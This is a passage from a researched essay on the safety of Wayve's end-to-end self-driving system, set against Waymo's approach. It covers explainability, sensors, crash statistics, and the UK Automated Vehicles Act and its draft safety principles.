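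"Guarantee" is a strong word for what such a layer can do. It can calculate whether a path breaks a speed limit, but the risk of a collision depends on what other road users do next. Waymo's checker also draws on reinforcement learning and techniques inspired by generative AI. Such a layer is closer to an additional check than a guarantee, and it is valuable if it fails in different situations from the system it checks.

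Wayve has also agreed to sell its driver with other safety software. Qualcomm (2026) announced a package for carmakers that combines Wayve's network with its own Active Safety software, and TelecomTV's report quotes Kendall on offering end-to-end driving "alongside" that software. Active safety usually includes automatic emergency braking. If Qualcomm's software can brake when Wayve's network would not, the package is a kind of hybrid.

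Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that Wayve's way of handling unusual traffic is one approach and that others may work too. He expects that deploying driverless systems safely across the United States will take at least a decade.

### What "safe by design" adds

Kendall does not expect scale to solve everything. He says that the present approach, given unlimited data, would produce a car that could drive anywhere, but that this is not feasible and the result would be little more than a lookup table. For now, he says, "we can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away". He wants an architecture that remains end-to-end but is functionally safe and has a behavioural safety case.

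Functional safety means keeping the car under control when a fault occurs, such as a camera failing or a computer restarting. Carmakers have an established standard for this, ISO 26262, and familiar remedies such as backup hardware. A behavioural safety case has to address dangerous driving that happens even when everything in the car works. The 2016 Tesla crash was partly an example of this, since investigators found that Autopilot had worked as programmed. For a learned driver, behavioural safety is much harder to show than functional safety, because nobody has written down what the network should do in each situation.

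It is less clear what the architecture consists of. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, published a funding announcement in February 2026 that credits Wayve with a "safety-by-design architecture". Claims Journal reports, a little more specifically, that Wayve's system produces a "safety map" of traffic as it unfolds and identifies safe paths. If the map is just another output, it may help the engineers but doesn't constrain the car. If the car cannot choose a path outside the map, the map is a hard constraint, and it differs from a hand-written one only because a network has learned the limits. A learned limit can adjust to an obstacle such as a fallen tree. However, a regulator cannot read it, and if one network produces both the limit and the driving, both can be wrong in the same situation. Kendall's objection to hard constraints makes most sense as an objection to hand-written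 ones.

Newman used almost the same phrase in 2022, "safety by design", and gave it a more concrete meaning. His company first built software that detects "stuff" without classifying it. If the software detects something moving, the car avoids any speed at which unpredictable behaviour by that object would put the car in danger. The system works out later whether the object is a cyclist or a horse, so the car could slow down for a kangaroo without recognising it. An end-to-end network might learn the same behaviour, but Newman's engineers can point to the part of the system responsible for it.

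A safety case also needs evidence, which Kendall acknowledges is hard to get. He said that general-purpose AI in the physical world still needs major research breakthroughs, and the first area he named was measurement. Developers need better ways to quantify how well a system drives and to find regressions, where a new version does worse than the old one. They also need more realistic simulators. A safety case for a learned driver would depend on these tools. Wayve also produces new versions of its large models every month. Any retraining can change behaviour that was fine before, so evidence about one version does not automatically apply to the next.

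Dickmann (2025), an independent engineer who has worked on automated driving for two decades, recalls in *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* that with modular systems, each new region or vehicle meant redoing part of the safety case. He thinks this helps explain why advanced functions remain confined to a few premium models. He thinks Wayve's approach should reduce this repetition, but that it shifts the difficulty to choosing data, evaluating the model offline and explaining its behaviour well enough for European approval. He expects these to be the hardest problems for end-to-end systems.

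Wayve is helping to develop methods for answering them. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes OASISS, which the university and Wayve created to standardise how datasets for self-driving vehicles are tested. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, OASISS is part of DriveSafeAI, a wider project that also covers generating test scenarios, system architecture, evaluating models and validating simulators. Innovate UK Business Connect says the methods suit both modular and end-to-end systems. That breadth is useful to the industry, but it means the framework does not explain how Wayve's own driver works. A network can also learn the wrong lesson from a dataset that covers every condition the car will meet.

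Wayve has advertised for someone to lead its safety case strategy for both robotaxis and driver assistance. The safety case is meant to cover areas from functional safety and cybersecurity to monitoring after deployment. The advertisement describes this intended scope but doesn't include any of the supporting evidence.

### Explaining what the car did

In Wayve's early years, people in the industry often told Kendall that end-to-end driving was not interpretable. He says the objection was probably reasonable five or ten years ago but isn't now, because engineers have good tools for studying how networks reason. He also calls it naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to be transparent enough for someone to trace an outcome to a single line of code.

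After Kendall told MPs about the bus, Newman said that a car could certainly make such a decision, but that people also need to know why it did so and whether the reason was good. "Explainability has to be a foundation of being able to be trustworthy," he said. He thought that after an incident, the company should be able to explain why the car drove as it did, correct what was wrong and prove that it had done so. He wanted an independent body with access to the data to be able to demand this after a near miss too.

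None of this requires code, so Kendall's point about code does not resolve it. An end-to-end developer can change the training data, retrain the network and rerun the incident in simulation. Proving that the correction made the car safer overall is harder, because the retrained network may now drive worse elsewhere. Waymo's design gives an investigator slightly more evidence. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a model in which one part combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs a set of objects along with less readable internal features, so an investigator can at least check whether the car had detected the cyclist.

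Eiichi Akashi, Nissan's technology chief, calls Wayve's system the "most advanced" but told Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Nissan is a customer, so his complaint carries more weight than a competitor's would.

Kendall's most distinctive answer is to question the model about its reasoning. When Wayve launched LINGO-1, he told Fortune (2023) that language was a powerful way to make a driving AI safe and understandable, and he now imagines regulators asking the questions. Engineers could test whether the model's answers match the real causes of its driving. Suppose the car brakes and the model mentions a cyclist, but the actual cause may have been the brake lights of the van ahead. In a simulator, engineers could remove the cyclist, leave the van and see whether the car still brakes just as hard. If it does, the explanation was wrong.

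Repeating this over thousands of scenes would show what share of the explanations are correct. Wayve is well placed to run the test because GAIA-3 can generate variations on a scene. A high share would support Kendall's argument far better than fluent answers do. Without that figure, an investigator may accept a plausible but wrong explanation and stop looking for the real cause.

### Cameras, radar and lidar

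Kendall calls the argument over sensors the wrong debate. He thinks cameras alone can reach human level. For cars that drive without supervision, he likes having cameras and radar all round and one lidar at the front, which he says most of the industry has settled on and costs under $2,000. This setup provides redundancy, and some accidents can be prevented only with perception that goes beyond vision. He also says that human error causes around 95 per cent of accidents, so a car that merely matched a human driver but never lost attention would prevent many of them. It probably would, but it would also make errors of its own, so the 95 per cent figure doesn't show how many accidents it would prevent overall.

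Tesla uses cameras as its only sensors. One argument for this, which a Sequoia host put to Kendall, is that cameras and radar can give a car conflicting readings. This is a real problem, because the software has to decide which sensor to rely on. But a car with only one kind of sensor can't detect that sensor's errors by comparing its readings with those of another kind.

Thirumalai says the miles Waymo has driven prove that self-driving cars should not rely on cameras alone. Lidar measures the shape of the scene, cameras capture signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed through heavy rain, fog or dust. The reasoning is sound, but Waymo's record comes from cars with all three sensors, so it cannot show how well they would have driven with only cameras.

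Kendall's flexibility suits a company that sells to carmakers that use different sensors. It is also consistent with his early research, in which better sensing was the way to reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Radar can detect a car that fog hides from a camera. Lidar supplies its own light, so it should be able to detect a white trailer against a bright sky.

Dickmann, a radar specialist, rode near Stuttgart in a Wayve car with cameras, a front radar and no lidar. In an old-town street that parked cars had narrowed to barely more than one lane, the car met a delivery van at a right-angled turn. It slowed early, kept to the right and got round without making the van brake hard. Dickmann had been sceptical, but the drive left him cautiously optimistic. However, it was a single drive at Wayve's invitation, on a dry morning. He thought the radar coverage was sparse and noted that heavy rain, snow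 and low sun would be the critical tests for a system that relies mainly on cameras.

### The crash record

The most informative crash figures come from the kind of system Kendall argues against. Waymo's analysis to the end of June 2026 covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. The company compares its own crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. It reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries, a reduction of 82 per cent, which implies about 185 such crashes compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

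For crashes with serious injuries or worse, the reduction is 95 per cent, but it is based on far fewer crashes. In the figures to March 2026, Waymo put the reduction at 94 per cent, or 47 fewer crashes. That means about three crashes where human drivers would have had 50. Three more would have cut the reduction to 88 per cent, so a few crashes can noticeably change the exact percentage, although the gap is still very large.

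Waymo compiles these figures itself, and the human baseline is an estimate, but the figures are hard to reconcile with "the worst of both worlds" as a claim about safety. The phrase may still be right about cost, since Waymo carries paying passengers in only about a dozen cities after more than a decade of development. The figures also don't show how much the checking layer contributes to safety compared with the maps, the lidar or the choice of where to operate.

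Wayve cannot yet offer a comparable record, because its London rides are still supervised. A crash count from those trips would reflect the alertness of the safety drivers as well as the quality of the software. The takeover rate would be more informative, but a careful driver often takes over when the car would have coped. Engineers can identify the dangerous cases by rerunning each takeover in simulation and letting the car carry on. Thirumalai explains that a simple replay is not enough, because the recorded traffic moves in the same way whatever the car does. The simulated road users have to react, and the result is only as good as the simulator's model of how they would. Wayve therefore still faces the measurement problem that Kendall put first.

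## How safe is safe enough: Kendall on regulation

A safety case has to show that a car is safe enough, and somebody has to decide how safe that is. When Kendall gave evidence to the House of Commons Transport Committee on 26 October 2022, he wanted Parliament to legislate during its current session. He committed Wayve to never deploying a self-driving car less safe than a careful and competent human driver.

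### What Kendall asked Parliament for

The government aimed to make self-driving vehicles legal by 2025. Kendall told the MPs that if the law did not pass in that parliamentary session, Britain would probably miss that date, and other countries would get the technology and its benefits first. He also said that the cars would need a safety operator behind the wheel for the next couple of years, and that it was misleading to keep promising that self-driving would arrive next year.

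Kendall had a direct interest in the timetable. Wayve was developing cars that would need nobody in the driver's seat, and it could not run them commercially in Britain without a new law. He told the MPs that the company had raised another $260 million and would be "in a really tough spot" if the law did not come. Wayve had also spent four years in discussions with the Law Commissions, the official bodies that recommend legal reforms, as they drew up proposals for self-driving vehicles. Kendall called the resulting proposals balanced, but by his own account they included many of Wayve's recommendations.

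Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, later than Kendall wanted. The delay doesn't seem to have deterred investors, who may have expected the law to pass eventually. Claims Journal put Wayve's total funding at $2.8 billion by July 2026.

Kendall also argued for legislation on safety grounds. He said that without rules, nobody would have a definition of "safe", and other companies might deploy cars that Wayve would not consider safe. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that Wayve could not deploy without a new law, because the old law restricted its competitors too. The warning makes more sense if it is about companies that keep a driver in the seat and call their product driver assistance, but encourage customers to treat it as self-driving.

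He was most enthusiastic about the proposals that dealt with this problem. The Law Commissions separated vehicles with a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who may have to take over, from those with "no user-in-charge". They also drew a clear legal line between self-driving and driver assistance. Kendall thought this would help the public know what they could trust.

His evidence was about vehicles and the companies that make them, and he did not discuss AI regulation or AI risk in general. He wanted the government to do more for British entrepreneurs and regretted that large foreign technology firms had bought so many British ideas. Wayve also sent the inquiry written evidence, which gives the company's position and not necessarily his.

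### The careful and competent driver

The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026) lists three safety standards that the Law Commissions had considered for self-driving vehicles: as safe as a careful and competent human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, and safer overall than the average human driver.

The average driver is the easiest standard to beat because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A car could beat it by avoiding these lapses and still handle a busy junction worse than a sober, attentive person would. The standard of a careful and competent driver is stricter because it requires both skill and care. A standard of no at-fault accidents is stricter still, since it rules out even the occasional crash that a good driver causes by misjudging a gap.

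Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions left the choice to ministers, who proposed the careful and competent standard in August 2022. In the government's consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. Kendall's commitment in October 2022 therefore matched what the government was already proposing to require.

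The House of Commons Transport Committee, in *Self-driving vehicles* (2023), called the standard "too weak and too vague" and asked for a clearer, more demanding threshold. On vagueness, it had heard from Khastgir, the Warwick safety researcher, that engineers would struggle to turn such an abstract idea into something they could build. On weakness, Ed Houghton of the consultancy DG Cities had asked people how much safer a self-driving vehicle would have to be before they used it regularly, and they told him twice as safe, or ten times.

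Jack Stilgoe, professor of science and technology policy at University College London, raised a more basic objection with the House of Commons Transport Committee in November 2022, saying that nobody knew what level of risk the public would accept. Even if average safety improved dramatically, the risk might fall on different people, and there would be new risks such as cyberattacks. If a self-driving car killed someone, a minister or manufacturer would find it very hard to defend it by citing an average. People tolerate far less risk from trains and planes, and Stilgoe thought they might demand that self-driving cars be safer by orders of magnitude and not be satisfied even if the cars matched the most careful driver.

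The minister told the committee that he expected to "turn the screw a bit" over time and worried that a standard written into an Act would be harder to raise. The Act therefore leaves some room, requiring the government to aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, and for better road safety overall than Britain would otherwise have.

In its 2026 paper, the Department for Transport chose "equivalent". It argued that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, that draft international rules use the same benchmark, and that extra demands would delay vehicles that could already save lives. The last argument is strong if the first vehicles meet the standard, but if they don't, deploying them early also brings the harm forward.

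The department has made some progress towards a less vague standard. Two government agencies have adapted the driving examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact definition for one type of system, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Neither step answers Stilgoe, because the public can still reject a precise standard. The department itself cites DG Cities research that found a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support.

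### From approval to withdrawal

Under the Act, a vehicle has to pass two stages before it can drive itself. The first, type approval, establishes that it meets technical standards, much as for any new car. The second, authorisation, is new and requires the Secretary of State for Transport to decide whether the vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test", meaning that its makers intend it to travel autonomously and that it can do so safely and legally.

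Authorisation also makes a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, legally responsible for how the vehicle drives itself, as the transport minister Lightwood (2025) explained in his statement to Parliament, *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*. A user-in-charge is not responsible for the driving while the self-driving feature is on, but becomes the driver again after a "transition demand", a timed request to take over. If the vehicle needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

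Regulation continues once the vehicle is on the road. An in-use regulator checks that it still passes the self-driving test, and the government can fine a company, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Separate investigators examine incidents without assigning blame, as investigators already do in aviation and rail. The Secretary of State must publish a report each year on how the vehicles have performed.

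This continuing supervision matters especially for a learned driver, whose behaviour can change with each retraining. It also lets the government correct a mistaken authorisation, but only after the vehicle has been driving among the public.

### Ten principles, based on behaviour

The Act requires a Statement of Safety Principles, which the Secretary of State must consider when applying the self-driving test. The draft of June 2026 has ten. A self-driving vehicle should:

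1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with all road users, especially the most vulnerable
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. take account of the territory where it operates

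Most of these describe behaviour that an examiner could observe. That suits end-to-end learning, because nothing in the list requires separate modules, a detailed map or lidar. The department also left explainability out of the principles, saying that other parts of the framework could deal with it better. Newman had told MPs that explainability must be a foundation of trust, so what those other parts require now matters a great deal.

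The department assumes that if a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver in the assessment, vehicles of that kind will be as safe as such drivers on the road. This inference is reasonable for people, and an examiner who watches a learner handle a roundabout doesn't also need to check that she would recognise a horse. But a network might handle the roundabout perfectly and fail to respond to the horse, so its good behaviour in a sample of situations is weaker evidence of how it will behave in others. The department acknowledges that automated vehicles differ from people and may bring different risks.

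Principle 9 comes closest to addressing this problem. Under it, a vehicle should recognise its limits, including the limits of its driving ability, and have a strategy for when it might exceed them. Some limits are easy to check. A car authorised for London can use its position to detect that it is about to leave, and a rain sensor can detect a downpour. But unfamiliar scenes can also exceed a network's ability, and recognising them requires either an estimate of epistemic uncertainty or reliable emergent caution. The more places a company wants its car to drive, the more the principle depends on recognising unfamiliar scenes, because fewer of the limits are geographic. The draft does not specify how a developer should demonstrate that a car can do this.

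Under Principle 10, human driving data used to judge whether a vehicle is safe should come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. On a narrow reading, this covers only the evidence for authorisation. Wayve's drives through hundreds of foreign cities would then count for little without British results, and so would an American crash record.

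If regulators also applied the principle to training data, Wayve would have to show that its common model had learned British rules. Training on local data would not be enough, because a network that copied a representative sample of British drivers would learn to speed. Becky Guy of the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents told the House of Commons Transport Committee that more than half of drivers exceed the limit on 30 mph roads, and about 18 per cent drive at 35 mph or more. Developers therefore have to filter the recordings or correct the network's behaviour afterwards, and either way they must decide what a careful driver would have done.

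### Why the draft has no number

Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department replied that early fleets would be too small to show whether they had met one. This is true for deaths, which are too rare for a small fleet to provide enough data.

Suppose a type of car causes *r* deaths per mile on average, and that deaths occur independently. The chance of no deaths in *n* miles is

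P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

We can find the highest death rate still plausible after a clean record by setting this chance at 5 per cent. That gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the death rate is about 3/n.

David Metz, a former chief scientist at the Department for Transport, told the committee that Britain has one road death per 140 million miles. For the upper bound to fall to that rate, the cars would have to drive 3 × 140 million, or 420 million miles, without a single death. A pilot fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 84 years to drive that far. Waymo's fleet had driven only about 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. Showing that the cars were twice as safe, as some of the people Houghton questioned wanted, would take 840 million miles without a death, and showing that they were ten times as safe would take 4.2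 billion.

Even these distances are optimistic. A car exactly as safe as the human average would cause an average of three deaths in 420 million miles, so it would have a one-in-twenty chance of driving that far without causing any. One death would raise the required distance to about 660 million miles. Metz's figure also covers all drivers. Careful and competent drivers presumably kill fewer people per mile, although nobody records their mileage separately. Miles that earlier versions of the network drove may not count.

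The argument is weaker for injuries, because they are far more common. The human baseline that Waymo uses for American cities is about one injury crash every 260,000 miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about 19 such crashes in the 5 million miles that the pilot fleet covers in a year. If the self-driving cars had nine, luck would be an unlikely explanation. A target for injuries could at least apply after the first year or two of a pilot. It would need to be chosen carefully, because British figures would differ and the department raises other difficulties, including gaps in some police forces' collision records and the differences between types of road.

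The same arithmetic applies to Kendall's commitment. Wayve cannot use a record of deaths to prove its cars are as safe as a careful and competent driver until it has driven hundreds of millions of miles. Until then, it would have to rely on simulation, test tracks, less serious incidents and its engineers' reasoning about how the system can fail. Kendall did not tell the MPs how much of this evidence Wayve would consider enough.

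### What the human-error figure measures

Kendall says human error causes 95 per cent of accidents, which is higher than the official figure. According to the Department for Transport, human error contributed to 88 per cent of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020.

Whether the figure is 95 or 88 per cent matters less than whether human error caused the collisions or only contributed to them. A driver may brake too late in the rain, on a worn road surface at a badly designed junction. The collision counts towards the 88 per cent, but a better road might have prevented it just as well as a better driver. Guy and the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety both made this point to the MPs. In a crash between two cars, automating one would also not remove an error made by the driver of the other.

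Automation would also add crashes. Suppose that self-driving cars would prevent 60 out of every 100 collisions. If they caused 20 new ones, the total would fall to 60, but if they caused 70, it would rise to 110. In both cases, human error would have contributed to 88 of the original 100. Collision records also leave out crashes that drivers prevented, perhaps by guessing that a child would follow a ball into the road, and an automated car has to prevent those too.

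### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The consultation on the principles closed on 9 September 2026, and the final wording may differ from the draft. Unsurprisingly, ITS UK, a trade association for transport technology, supports the draft, calling it a "strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

Type approval is due to draw on a United Nations regulation on automated driving. The draft requires safety at least equal to that of "a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers would need a structured safety case and a company-wide system for managing safety, and they would have to monitor vehicles in service. In June the department expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if the UN adopted it. A common standard would particularly help a company like Wayve, which wants to sell the same driving system in many countries.

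Since 15 May 2026, companies in Britain have been able to apply for an Automated Passenger Services permit, which allows passenger trials with or without a safety driver. But Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator had completed even the first stage of the process in London by early September. The cars in Wayve and Uber's service run under ordinary private hire licences, so a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel and remains legally responsible.

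Popa calls the reason for the driver "legal rather than technical". That is true of the licence, but a permit scheme already allowed driverless trials when the service began, so a missing law no longer fully explains why the cars have drivers. The scheme was less than four months old, though, so the companies' choice to use drivers does not show that the cars could not have managed without them. The person behind the wheel is legally the driver, so calling the rides autonomous blurs the distinction that Kendall had wanted the public to understand.

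The next dispute is over who controls the fleets. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reported on 1 November that a London Assembly committee wants Transport for London to issue and withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes under the full regulations planned for 2027. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) treats road danger as one issue alongside congestion, accessibility and job losses.

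Kendall had told MPs that cars are driven only 3 or 4 per cent of the time, so sharing self-driving ones could mean fewer vehicles on the road. Stilgoe warned that they could instead worsen congestion, as empty cars entered crowded city centres and passengers abandoned public transport. Even a smaller number of cars could create more traffic if each one drove all day. A limit on fleet size would contain that risk but also slow the collection of the crash data that the department lacks.
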